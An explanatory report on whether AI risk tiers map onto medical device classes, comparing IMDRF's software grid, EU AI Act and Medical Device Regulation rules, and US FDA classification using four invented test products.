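# Whether AI risk categories carry over between national systems of device and software classification

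## Hazard lists, risk tiers and device classes

An AI risk category labels an AI system, or a harm it could cause, by how dangerous it is or how closely someone should check it. Governments have begun to write these categories into laws and guidelines. Medical regulators were sorting products by danger well before that, which is why a heart valve gets much more outside scrutiny than a bandage before it reaches the market. Software that reads X-rays with AI is both an AI system and a medical device, so it can carry both kinds of label, and it gets more labels in each country where it is sold. Whether these labels correspond to one another is an open question. If "high-risk AI" in one country reliably meant a certain class of medical device there or elsewhere, regulators could rely on one another's decisions and makers could prepare one set of evidence. Otherwise, a product may face heavy checks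 in one country and almost none in another.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed in March 2025. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

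Suppose a program that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis, a lung infection that spreads through the air, overlooks one sick person in ten. The hazard is the missed case. A hazardous situation arises when a clinician trusts the clear result and sends the patient home. The harm is what the untreated disease does to the patient and to anyone the patient infects. The risk depends on how often this happens. Among 1,000 people, the program misses about two cases if 20 people are ill and about ten if 100 are. The hazard is the same in both groups, but the risk is five times as high where the disease is more common.

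### Three ways of sorting

A hazard taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm AI can cause, such as biased decisions, leaked personal data or false medical advice. Researchers compiled one, AIR 2024, from government rules and company policies. Taxonomies usually do not rank their entries, and an entry creates no legal duty by itself. One chatbot may fall under a dozen entries.

A risk tier applies to a whole AI system and determines what its maker or user must do. An AI law might ban the systems in its top tier, require documentation and human oversight in the tier below, and set few requirements for the rest. Lawmakers often write these tiers to cover more than physical injury, so a system that turns down loan applicants may be in a high tier although it cannot injure anyone.

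A medical product's device class depends mainly on the bodily harm the product could do. In *Principles of Medical Devices Classification* (2012), the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a voluntary group of regulators and device companies, recommended four classes. Class A holds the least hazardous products, such as bandages. Class B includes hypodermic needles, class C includes lung ventilators, and class D includes heart valves and implantable defibrillators. If two classification rules apply to one product, it goes in the higher class.

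GHTF considered the usual name for this, a risk-based scheme, a misnomer because the rules are based only on the hazard and not on the probability of harm. Regulators account for probability afterwards, by asking for more evidence when, for example, the technology is immature or the user has no training. So the fivefold difference in missed tuberculosis cases would not move the X-ray program into another class. GHTF also let regulators depart from the rules when their own experience with a type of device justified it, which left room for national differences from the start.

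A product's class mostly determines who reviews it before it goes on sale. Under GHTF's *Principles of Conformity Assessment for Medical Devices* (2012), the maker of a class A device normally signs a declaration that the device meets the requirements and keeps a technical file, which it does not have to submit before sale. For class B, the regulator or an independent body checks that the maker has a working quality system but does not normally read the file. For class C, it also reviews a summary of the file before sale, and for class D it reviews that summary in depth. When an independent body does these checks, they are called third-party assessment. In the European Union, national authorities designate private companies, known as notified bodies, to do them.

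### Intended purpose and software

Device classification starts from the intended purpose, which is the use the maker states in its specifications, instructions and other information. Niemiec (2022), in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, points out that both factors regulators use to rank medical software follow from this stated use, not from the technology. A neural network and a pencil-and-paper formula turned into an app should therefore get the same class if their makers state the same purpose. Makers also have some control over the class, since they write the stated purpose.

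Software as a medical device is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical medical device. A phone app that displays MRI scans for diagnosis qualifies, but the code that drives an infusion pump does not, because the pump cannot work without it.

Four invented products allow a like-for-like comparison of countries. All are software without their own hardware, and each has the same intended purpose in every country.

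| Product | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | Chest X-rays of adults | A flag for suspected tuberculosis | A clinician, who decides on further tests |
| Sepsis alert | Hospital records of admitted patients | A score, and a warning above a set threshold | Ward staff, who examine the patient |
| Symptom chatbot | Symptoms that a patient describes to a language model | Advice on whether to seek care | The patient, with no clinician involved |
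| Benefit screener | Applications for a publicly funded health service | A score for each application | The official who decides on the application |

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that must be treated quickly. The benefit screener assesses only applicants' eligibility for the service, not illness.

### The Forum's grid

Older device rules suit software badly because they classify a device by how deeply it enters the body, how long it stays there and what energy it delivers. A program that prints a score does none of these things. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, or the Forum), the successor to GHTF, proposed different criteria in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). An official of the US Food and Drug Administration led the group that wrote it. According to the National Law Review, regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan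 and Sweden took part, along with industry groups.

The grid has two axes, the seriousness of the patient's condition and the weight of the software's output in the medical decision:

| Patient's condition | Output only informs | Output drives care | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients or public health, and category I the lowest. In a critical condition, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline, or to limit harm to public health. A serious condition progresses moderately and is often curable, and a short delay is not normally fatal. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment. The category also depends on how the software's output is used. Output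 used to treat or diagnose leads to immediate or near-term action. Output that drives clinical management guides the next test or treatment, for instance by sorting patients by urgency. Output that only informs lays out options or gathers data and does not lead to prompt action.

The X-ray reader's column depends on the verb used to describe what it does. IMDRF counts software that screens for or detects a disease as diagnosing, and software that triages patients or aids a diagnosis as driving care. The reader flags suspected cases for a clinician to follow up, so it drives care. The row is less clear. Tuberculosis is often curable, which suggests "serious", but "critical" seems the better reading because the disease can kill and it spreads, and IMDRF's definition of a critical condition includes public health. One of IMDRF's own examples, software that screens for highly communicable pathogens,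 is in category IV. "Critical" puts the reader in category III, while "serious" would put it in category II. If the maker advertised the same program as detecting tuberculosis, it would be in category IV.

The sepsis alert almost certainly concerns a critical condition. Its column is debatable because a warning on a ward calls for near-term action, which is the mark of treating or diagnosing. But the Forum also lists identifying early signs of a disease under driving care. That description fits the alert better because staff still make the diagnosis, so the alert belongs in category III.

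The symptom chatbot also drives care, because it triages. Its users may report anything from a sore throat to crushing chest pain, and IMDRF gives software that spans several conditions the highest category that applies. IMDRF also counts a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support. The chatbot is therefore also category III. GHTF's general principles treat lay use as a reason to require more evidence rather than a higher class, so even the two international schemes treat lay use differently.

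The benefit screener falls outside the grid, which covers only software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Deciding who qualifies for a public service is not a medical purpose. IMDRF excludes software for patient registration and scheduling for the same reason. The grid's axes don't fit the screener either, because an application has no state of health and a ruling on eligibility is not a clinical decision. The screener can still harm people, since a wrong score may deprive a sick applicant of months of care, but any scheme that first tests for medical purpose will miss that harm. If the maker claimed instead that the software ranked applicants by medical urgency, it would be doing triage and the grid would apply.

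### What the Forum added in 2025

The X-ray reader, the sepsis alert and the symptom chatbot all sit in one cell, although they can go wrong in quite different ways. The Forum was aware of such differences in 2014, when it listed many things that affect safety, including how much users depend on the output and whether they can spot an error. But it let only two factors set the category, so transparency, for example, does not affect a product's category.

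IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the grid. It covers a wider range of products, including software inside physical devices, and organises the description of a product under four headings: medical problem, context of use, software function and change over time. Much of the detail is relevant to AI. Makers should state how independently the software acts, from producing output for a user to consider to producing output that takes effect without human intervention. They should also state whether users can understand how it reaches its output, whether it retrains itself or changes only when the maker or user updates it, and which subgroups of patients it serves.

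In one of the Forum's worked examples, software searches health records for prediabetes and passes patients above a threshold to a clinician. It does not report patients below the threshold, so no one reviews the cases it misses. The sepsis alert has the same weakness, and the chatbot's is worse because a patient it wrongly reassures may never see a clinician. These weaknesses do not change where the three products fall on the grid.

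The 2025 document also widens the idea of harm. Software mostly does damage through information that is wrong, late or missing, and IMDRF suggests counting a loss of effectiveness as harm alongside injury. Bias in a decision system would then count as harm even if no one could identify an injured patient. This brings device classification closer to AI hazard lists, which usually include bias. Because experts disagree on how to estimate the chance that software will fail, IMDRF says assessors may assume that it will and estimate the chance of harm from the other circumstances.

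The Forum declined to set a single correct category for any product and disclaimed any convergence of national rules. It also accepted that some answers, such as how a group of users will take in the software's information, may differ between jurisdictions. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026) still lists both the 2014 and the 2025 documents. The group's members include Brazil, the European Union and the United States, but not India. A separate group on AI submitted a draft framework in January 2026, which, according to IMDRF (2026), covers the life of an AI device from design to decommissioning.

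### What a clean mapping requires

A mapping is a rule that translates the categories of one scheme into those of another. A mapping from AI tiers to device classes should meet four conditions before a regulator relies on it, any of which can fail independently. As a hypothetical example, a country's AI law might have high, medium and low tiers while its device law has classes A to D.

The mapping must cover every product. The country's AI law puts a program that marks school exams in the high tier, but device law has no class for it because it has no medical use, so the mapping does not cover it.

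Risk tiers carry over to device classes only if each tier corresponds to one class. If the high tier contains both an app that suggests insulin doses, which is class C, and a program that controls an implanted defibrillator, which is class D, then knowing that a product is high-tier is not enough to determine its class.

Risk categories carry over between two systems only if neither reverses the other's order of risk, though one may put two products at the same level when the other separates them. Lawmakers might put a mood diary for teenagers in the high tier because it could manipulate them, and a ventilator controller in the medium tier because nurses watch it. If the device regulator has the diary in class A and the controller in class C, the product with the higher tier has the lower class.

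The duties attached to each category must also be similar. If the high tier requires a public summary of the training data and class D requires an outside review of clinical evidence, meeting the first requirement does not help a maker meet the second, even if the two categories cover exactly the same products.

An existing mapping can be used to test these conditions, though it starts from the Forum's grid and not from an AI law. European Union guidance of 2019 assigns a device class to each of the grid's nine cells. *Impact of the Regulatory Framework on Medical Device Software Manufacturers* (Beckers and Van Hoydonck, 2023) prints the two tables one after the other. European classes rise from I through IIa and IIb to III, so their numerals don't match those of the categories. Category IV becomes class III, category III becomes class IIb, and categories II and I both become class IIa. Every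 cell has a class, no category is split between classes, and the order is never reversed. The translation still loses information, because class IIa does not show whether the software was in category II or category I.

Because of the merger, even a program that only informs care for a minor condition falls into Class IIa under Rule 11, the software rule in the EU device regulation, and so needs third-party assessment by a notified body. Beckers and Van Hoydonck, who work for a consultancy in Leuven, argue that this adds cost and delay and may make Europe a less attractive place to launch such products first. A patient advocate might reply that the outside check is worth the money.

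The condition about duties cannot be tested here because IMDRF attached no legal controls to its categories. It compared them to the classes for laser protection, which only sort products by level. All the obligations come from the European side. American regulators drew on the same grid to build a different system, so, as Beckers and Van Hoydonck note, two products with the same intended use may be classified differently in Europe and the United States.

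## European Union law, which ties the AI tier to the device class

The European Union regulates medical software through two laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts medical products into classes. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on a high-risk tier. Makers of certain other systems, such as chatbots, only have to make clear that people are dealing with AI, and most remaining systems carry almost no duties. Whether the AI Act treats medical software as high-risk depends mainly on its class under the device regulation, so its maker has to determine the class first.

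### Rule 11 and the device class

Software comes under device law only if its maker gives it a medical purpose that concerns individual patients. *Regulatorische Einordnung KI-basierter Produkte für die medizinische Anwendung* (Luckner and Lauer, 2025) illustrates this with a Swiss Army knife, which can be used for a medical procedure but is not a medical device. (Luckner works at the German health ministry and Lauer at the country's medical device agency.) A general chatbot that can answer questions about illness is likewise not a device until its maker presents it as medical. The way the application frames its answers also counts as evidence of its purpose, so a disclaimer may not keep it outside device law if it goes on to diagnose its users.

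Once software counts as a device, Rule 11 of the regulation determines its class:

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| The same, if the decision could cause death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| Monitors processes in the body | IIa |
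| Monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| Anything else | I |

A literal reading of the rule would put the X-ray reader and the sepsis alert in class III, because a wrong decision about tuberculosis or sepsis can kill. The usual reading follows European guidance, which, as Luckner and Lauer note, recommends applying the first part of the rule by analogy with the Forum's grid. That puts both products in class IIb. The guidance is not binding, so a cautious notified body could still argue for class III.

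Little AI software is likely to be in class I. One possible example is an app that estimates fertile days for people who want to conceive, since nobody uses the result to diagnose or treat a disease. If the maker sells the same calculation for contraception, another rule puts it in class IIb. Makers always need a notified body for devices in the higher classes, but for a class I device they need one only if it is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument.

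### How the class decides the tier

The AI Act uses the same dividing line. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product under one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require third-party assessment of the product. Annex I lists laws on toys, lifts and pressure equipment, as well as the Medical Device Regulation and its counterpart for laboratory tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain that the Act builds on each sector's existing risk ranking without altering it.

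Software sold on its own is itself the product, so it automatically meets the first of these conditions. The only open question is whether it needs third-party assessment. The idea of a safety component matters for AI inside a larger device, such as a program that adjusts the dose in an infusion pump.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) applies this test to each device class. Ordinary class I devices need no notified body and so are not high-risk. Sterile, measuring and reusable surgical devices in class I, and all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, are high-risk if they contain AI of the relevant kind. The Group consists of representatives of the member states, and the EU's AI Board also endorsed the document. It has no legal force, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret EU law with binding effect.

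The AI tier depends on the device class, and not the other way round. The Group points out that a high-risk label under the AI Act does not raise a product's device class. A maker also cannot change the device class by arguing about the AI tier. Anyone who knows that a program is in class IIb can work out its AI tier, but a regulator elsewhere who knows only that a device is high-risk cannot tell whether it is in class IIa or class III. The mapping therefore fails one of the conditions for a clean mapping, that each tier should correspond to one class.

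Luckner and Lauer object to the name of the tier for a related reason. A reusable surgical instrument with AI would be high-risk although device law places it in the lowest class, so they question how the Act's "risk-based" approach works. In their account, high-risk systems are the ones legislators thought needed particular scrutiny. Luckner and Lauer also doubt that many such class I products will appear, since a maker may decide that training and testing a model is not worth the effort for a simple device. They expect most AI devices to be in class IIa or above, and therefore high-risk.

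Hospitals may make devices for their own use without a notified body, and both the Coordination Group and Luckner and Lauer conclude that such devices are not high-risk under Article 6(1), however dangerous they are. If a hospital writes its own sepsis alert and a company sells a program with the same code, only the company's version is high-risk, although missing a case of sepsis is equally dangerous with either. A commercial class IIa program for a minor skin complaint would also be in a higher AI tier than the hospital's alert, even though it poses less risk.

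Lawyers don't fully agree about class I. In *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke warns that makers of class I software cannot use self-certification to argue their way out of the tier. It relies on a passage in the European Commission's draft about sectors where makers may skip the notified body if they follow official technical standards. The Commission treats that option as equivalent to third-party assessment, so using it does not lower the tier. But Osborne Clarke also observes that device law has no such option. Class I makers have no notified body to opt out of, because the law doesn't require one. This supports the Coordination Group's reading, which Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, shares. Interviewed for Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under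 the AI Act* (2026), he puts the boundary at roughly class IIa.

### Annex III, a route that does not depend on the class

Class I software, and software that is not a device, can still be high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list spans eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A dangerous but unlisted use is not high-risk under Article 6(2), although the Commission can amend the list.

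Two of the listed uses are especially relevant to health. One is AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge who qualifies for essential public benefits and services, including health care. The other is AI that ranks emergency calls, sets priorities for sending ambulances, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's draft gives the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. That system would be high-risk, but it might not count as a medical device, since it need not provide information about a patient's illness. A chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis might also be high-risk. The draft excludes tools that manage appointments, identify patients or transcribe emergency calls.

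Software can also count as high-risk under the biometrics entry, which a maker who reads only the device rules could miss. The draft's example is a system that records how patients walk, infers their state of health and sorts them into early or advanced stages of a disease. Heart and brain signals also count as biometric data, so the entry could cover many tools for monitoring chronic illness.

Some triage tools are high-risk under both routes, because they are devices that need a notified body and also appear in Annex III. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the makers of such products follow the assessment that device law requires, so a triage tool does not need two separate assessments.

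Annex III and device law treat human oversight differently. Under the usual reading of Rule 11, leaving the decision to a clinician can lower a product's class. For Annex III, the European Commission holds that human involvement cannot change the classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. Oversight is a duty that comes with the tier. A maker who adds a clinician to the process might therefore lower a triage tool's device class without changing its AI tier.

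Listed systems that pose no significant risk are exempt if they perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The maker judges whether the system qualifies, records the reasons and registers the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies. In the draft's employment examples, a tool that sorts CVs into a searchable database is exempt, while one that scores applicants' answers is high-risk because the scores influence who gets an interview. The Commission also treats several linked AI systems as one if their joint output influences a decision, which stops a maker from dividing a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts.

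### The four test products under both laws

All four test products are high-risk in the European Union, though they get there differently:

| Product | Device class | Route to the high-risk tier | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | IIb | Device class | Notified body |
| Sepsis alert | IIb | Device class | Notified body |
| Symptom chatbot | IIb | Device class, and Annex III if it sorts emergencies | Notified body |
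| Benefit screener | None | Annex III | The maker |

The X-ray reader could also fall in class IIa or III, depending on how severe a condition assessors consider tuberculosis and how literally they read Rule 11. The AI tier is the same in all three classes. Much of the argument over Rule 11 is about how far above class I a product belongs, but the AI Act's duties depend on whether it is above class I at all.

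The sepsis alert is in class IIb because it gives information for decisions about treatment. If its maker describes it as watching vital signs, the monitoring part of Rule 11 also puts it in that class. The alert covers patients already admitted to hospital, so it does not triage emergencies. If the maker offered it to emergency departments for deciding whom to see first, Annex III would probably apply as well.

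The symptom chatbot is in class IIb for the same reasons that put it in the Forum's category III. It must also make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. That duty is usually associated with a lower tier, but it also applies to high-risk systems, and the Coordination Group notes that it does not depend on the device class.

The benefit screener has no device class, but it falls under Annex III of the AI Act if the service is essential and a public authority runs the screener or has someone else run it. This holds even if an official takes the final decision. The exemption does not seem to apply, because the screener's score for each application influences the decision and probably involves profiling. A version that only checked whether applicants had filled in every box might be exempt. A version that scored applicants on their social behaviour could be banned. Luckner and Lauer give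 social scoring for access to essential health services, where it causes unjustified disadvantage, as an example of a banned practice.

Products in the same tier therefore go through different checks. Among Annex III uses, only certain biometric systems need a notified body, so the screener's maker assesses its own compliance. Device law requires a notified body to assess the three medical products. A regulator in another country could reasonably give more weight to a European high-risk assessment of the X-ray reader than to one of the screener.

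The AI Act's duties also go beyond those of device law. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health, examine their training data for bias, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Device law already requires clinical data that represent the intended patients, so the two laws overlap on data. The Coordination Group describes the AI Act as complementary to the device regulations, because they do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. Makers may use a single technical file and one quality system for both laws.

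### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Union's July regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The benefit screener must therefore meet the duties eight months before the X-ray reader. On a plain reading, a triage device that is high-risk by both routes would have to meet the earlier date.

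Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by a Spanish law firm, explains that the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether standards were available. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates tell makers when the rules start, but the standards may not be ready by then. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. A maker who follows an official standard is presumed to comply, so each missing standard leaves more room for dispute between makers and notified bodies.

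Some existing products may avoid the duties for years. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without new duties until it significantly changes the design. Two X-ray readers in the same class could face different duties because one reached the market in July 2028 and the other in September. The rule gives makers a reason not to change their software, which is awkward for AI products that need updating as patients and scanners change.

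The regulation also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Functions that only assist users or improve performance no longer count. The Commission had proposed the same reading in its May draft. A component can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its maker intended. In the draft's example, a program that tunes a gas boiler to save energy is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, but a program that only schedules the heating is not.

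This matters less for medical software than the attention it received suggests. It may take some AI features inside larger machines out of the high-risk tier, such as one that extends the battery life of a hospital bed's motor. It does not affect software sold on its own, which is high-risk as a product and not as a component. None of the four test products changes tier.

In a third change, the July regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I and left medical devices in Section A. Products under the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies to products under the laws in Section B, and legislators are to write equivalent requirements into the sector's own law. The Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws, according to Cuatrecasas, but the final text moved only machinery.

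AI in machinery can still be high-risk after the move, because the classification test in Article 6(1) continues to apply. Only the source of the duties has changed. Two high-risk products can now fall under different rules, so the label has become a less reliable guide to what a maker must do.

Medical device makers got a smaller concession. Where device law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission may limit specific duties under the AI Act, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. Until then, it is unclear exactly how much of the AI Act will apply to a class IIb program in addition to device law. Notified bodies designated under device law may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices begin, so bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act by then.

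The Commission moved the closing date for consultation on its draft guidelines from 23 June to 23 July. It promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft leaves room for separate guidance on individual sectors. Medical device makers would probably find that more useful, because most of the draft's examples for Article 6(1) come from machines, vehicles and household appliances.

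### The proposal to move medical devices out

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of device law, COM(2025) 1023, which would treat medical devices as the July regulation treated machinery. The device rules would become the main rulebook for medical AI, and makers would deal with AI requirements during the normal device assessment. Lölfing told Eglovitch that AI in cars is already treated similarly. The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11, which Osborne Clarke says may change which software needs a notified body.

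Rewriting Rule 11 could have a large effect on the AI tier even if legislators left the AI Act untouched. Every program that moved from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body's assessment, so it would lose its high-risk status unless Annex III covered it. A revision meant to reduce the burden of device law would then also remove the AI Act's training data checks and automatic logging requirement for those programs.

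The industry's main objection is that one product has to satisfy two laws. Makers fear duplicate testing, documentation and reporting, and small companies have fewer people to do the work. According to the July regulation, the burden has been heavier than expected, and standards should cover both sets of rules at once. Lölfing advises makers to put their evidence on data, robustness and human oversight into their device file instead of running a separate AI Act exercise. If makers can do that, a skeptic might question the need for the second law.

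The best reason for keeping the AI Act's duties is that device law developed around physical harm to patients. A program that reads X-rays well overall could miss more cases among older women, or a hospital might be unable to reconstruct why the program cleared a patient. Device law's rules on clinical data partly address the first problem, but the AI Act covers bias more explicitly, and its logging duty directly addresses the second. The July regulation justifies the Act on similar grounds, describing it as a complement to product law that covers bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and lack of transparency.

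Whether a move would weaken protection depends on what the device rules require afterwards. For machinery, the July regulation obliges the Commission to add requirements that match the AI Act's and take effect by 2 August 2028, so that no gap opens. Lölfing calls it likely that the AI-specific obligations for medical devices will go into rules under the Medical Device Regulation. A similar binding duty with a deadline would remove most of the concern. Without one, medical AI could be subject to neither set of requirements for some time.

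The proposal was pending in June, when Eglovitch described it, and the July regulation kept devices in Section A. In October, European Parliament Research still gave 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The Parliament and the Council must agree before the proposal becomes law, so makers cannot yet rely on it.

### Whether people classify consistently

When an AI system's tier depends on its class under another law, the tier's reliability depends on the people who apply both laws. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the risk assessment to the company that makes or uses the system. That company benefits from a lower tier because it means less work.

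In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how people cope with the Act's classification rules. They turned the rules into an online questionnaire, which two legal experts checked against the law, and recruited 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified a real AI project while researchers watched. The other 67 used the questionnaire on their own, and the software recorded their clicks.

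The third-party condition in Article 6(1) caused the most trouble. Of the 67 people working alone, 21 reported difficulty with a particular question, and nine of them named the one on whether other EU product law requires a third-party check. To answer it, they needed to know the details of laws they had never worked with. People also struggled with "safety component", which machinery law defines differently. Some of those whom the researchers watched answered questions about banned practices wrongly because they considered how people might misuse their system instead of its intended purpose.

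Ten of the eleven observed participants filled in a follow-up survey, and five of them said they felt confident using the tool without help. Participants in the larger group rated access to an expert as the most helpful kind of support, but only about 9% clicked on the expert's contact details. The group opened definitions and examples more often.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but did not compare different people's answers for the same product, so their study doesn't show how often two people would give one system different tiers. Their results may also be a poor guide to medical software, because none of the eleven projects they observed was medical. The projects included battery recycling, air conditioning and video cameras on trains. A device maker already knows whether it needs a notified body, because it must know this before it can sell its product. It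 is more likely to struggle with Rule 11, or with noticing that Annex III also applies.

In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, the German organisation appliedAI reviewed more than 100 AI systems that companies used and found the classification of about 40% unclear. Legislators have since changed the text, and the Commission has added its draft guidelines, so the share today may well be lower. No comparable count exists for the final law. Repeating the review with the same systems could show whether the guidance helps.

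Even with perfect agreement about the rules, small choices by a maker can change the result. The symptom chatbot shows this well, because the same underlying language model could support all of these products:

| Stated purpose of the chatbot | Device class | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explains illnesses in general terms | None | Must make clear that it is AI |
| Books appointments | None | Must make clear that it is AI |
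| Advises a patient whether to seek care | IIb | High-risk through its device class |
| Assesses emergency patients and ranks them by urgency | IIb, possibly III | High-risk by both routes |
| Orders an emergency queue without assessing anyone's condition | None | High-risk through Annex III only |

A single sentence may be the only difference between the first purpose and the third. A chatbot that explains that meningitis can cause fever and a stiff neck is giving general information. If it tells a user with those symptoms to go to hospital now, it is doing triage. Because a language model writes a new answer for each user, it can start doing triage without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

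Makers can try to keep a general chatbot from being classed as a medical device by training it to refuse personal health questions and by describing it narrowly. Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft as treating foreseeable uses as part of the intended purpose unless the maker clearly excludes them in its documentation, advertising and terms of service. A maker that vaguely advertises "answers to all your health questions" would therefore have trouble arguing that it never meant to advise patients. Another company that offers the general chatbot to patients for triage may take on the maker's duties under the AI Act.

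## United States device classes without a general federal AI tier

The United States has no federal law that sorts AI systems into risk tiers, so it has no direct equivalent of the European high-risk label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI under ordinary device law. For most other AI, the duties depend on who uses the system and in which state.

### How the FDA assigns a class

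American device law has three classes. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, which require the maker to register with the FDA, follow manufacturing rules and report serious injuries. A device goes into class II if general controls are not enough but the FDA knows the type well enough to write special controls, such as a particular performance test. Class III is for devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm, and for which neither kind of control gives enough assurance.

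An American maker starts by looking for a similar product, whereas a European maker starts from the device's stated purpose. After Congress passed the modern device law in 1976, expert panels sorted the devices then on sale into about 1,700 types, each with a class. A product that fits an existing type takes that type's class. The FDA identifies device types by three-letter product codes, and its public database gives the class and usual route to market for each code.

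Most class II devices reach the market through premarket notification, also called 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker names a device already legally on sale and argues that its own is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ, as long as the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. Once the FDA clears the new device, other makers can compare their products with it.

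A new device with nothing comparable on the market falls into class III automatically, whatever its risk. The maker can then use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to place the device in class I or II. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with its own special controls, and competitors can claim equivalence to it. Devices that stay in class III need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

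A product's class does not fully determine who reviews it. Most class I device types and some class II types are exempt from premarket notification. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) mentions one such class II type, a group of external devices for sexual function, and states that a class I device is not necessarily "low risk" under that policy.

### A class that depends on what came before

Breast cancer software shows how much a device's class can depend on the history of its product type. In 1998 the FDA approved the first program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to recheck. It had no predecessor, so it went into class III and needed premarket approval, as did later programs of the same type. In 2017 another company used the De Novo route for a program that helped radiologists judge whether a lesion was cancerous, which the FDA put in class II. For more than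 two years, software that only pointed to a spot was in a higher class than software that helped to interpret one. The FDA moved the older type down to class II in January 2020, once it had enough experience to write special controls.

The FDA can also move a device type to a higher class. In 2014 it moved tanning lamps from class I, where they had been exempt from premarket notification, to class II because of the risk of skin cancer, although the lamps were no more dangerous than before.

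An FDA class therefore reflects both how dangerous a type of device is and how much the FDA knew about it when it last classified it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's grid does not account for the regulator's experience, so it would not have produced the FDA's ranking of the two kinds of mammogram software between 2017 and 2020. To translate an FDA class into its own system, a foreign regulator also needs the product code and its history.

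### Decision support that is not a device

Some clinical software has no device class because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. These include software that supports clinicians' decisions, if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets those criteria. The guidance does not bind makers, but they would be unwise to ignore it.

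Under the first test, software that analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern of repeated measurements is always a device. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor form such a pattern, but a single blood sugar result is ordinary medical information. Under the second test, the software must work with the kind of medical information clinicians use in caring for patients, and well-accepted sources must support that information's relevance. A heart risk calculator fails this test if it adds genetic variants with no established link to the diagnosis.

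The third test requires the software to give a health professional recommendations and leave the judgment to them. Software that offers a ranked list of treatments passes. Software fails if it gives a definite diagnosis, or if it advises patients or caregivers, however mild their condition.

The fourth test requires that the professional be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. The FDA expects a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. In one FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device because its maker does not tell clinicians which patient information it uses, how independent the validation data were or what drove the recommendation. The FDA also holds that clinicians cannot properly review advice they must act on at once, partly because people rely more heavily on automated suggestions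 when short of time.

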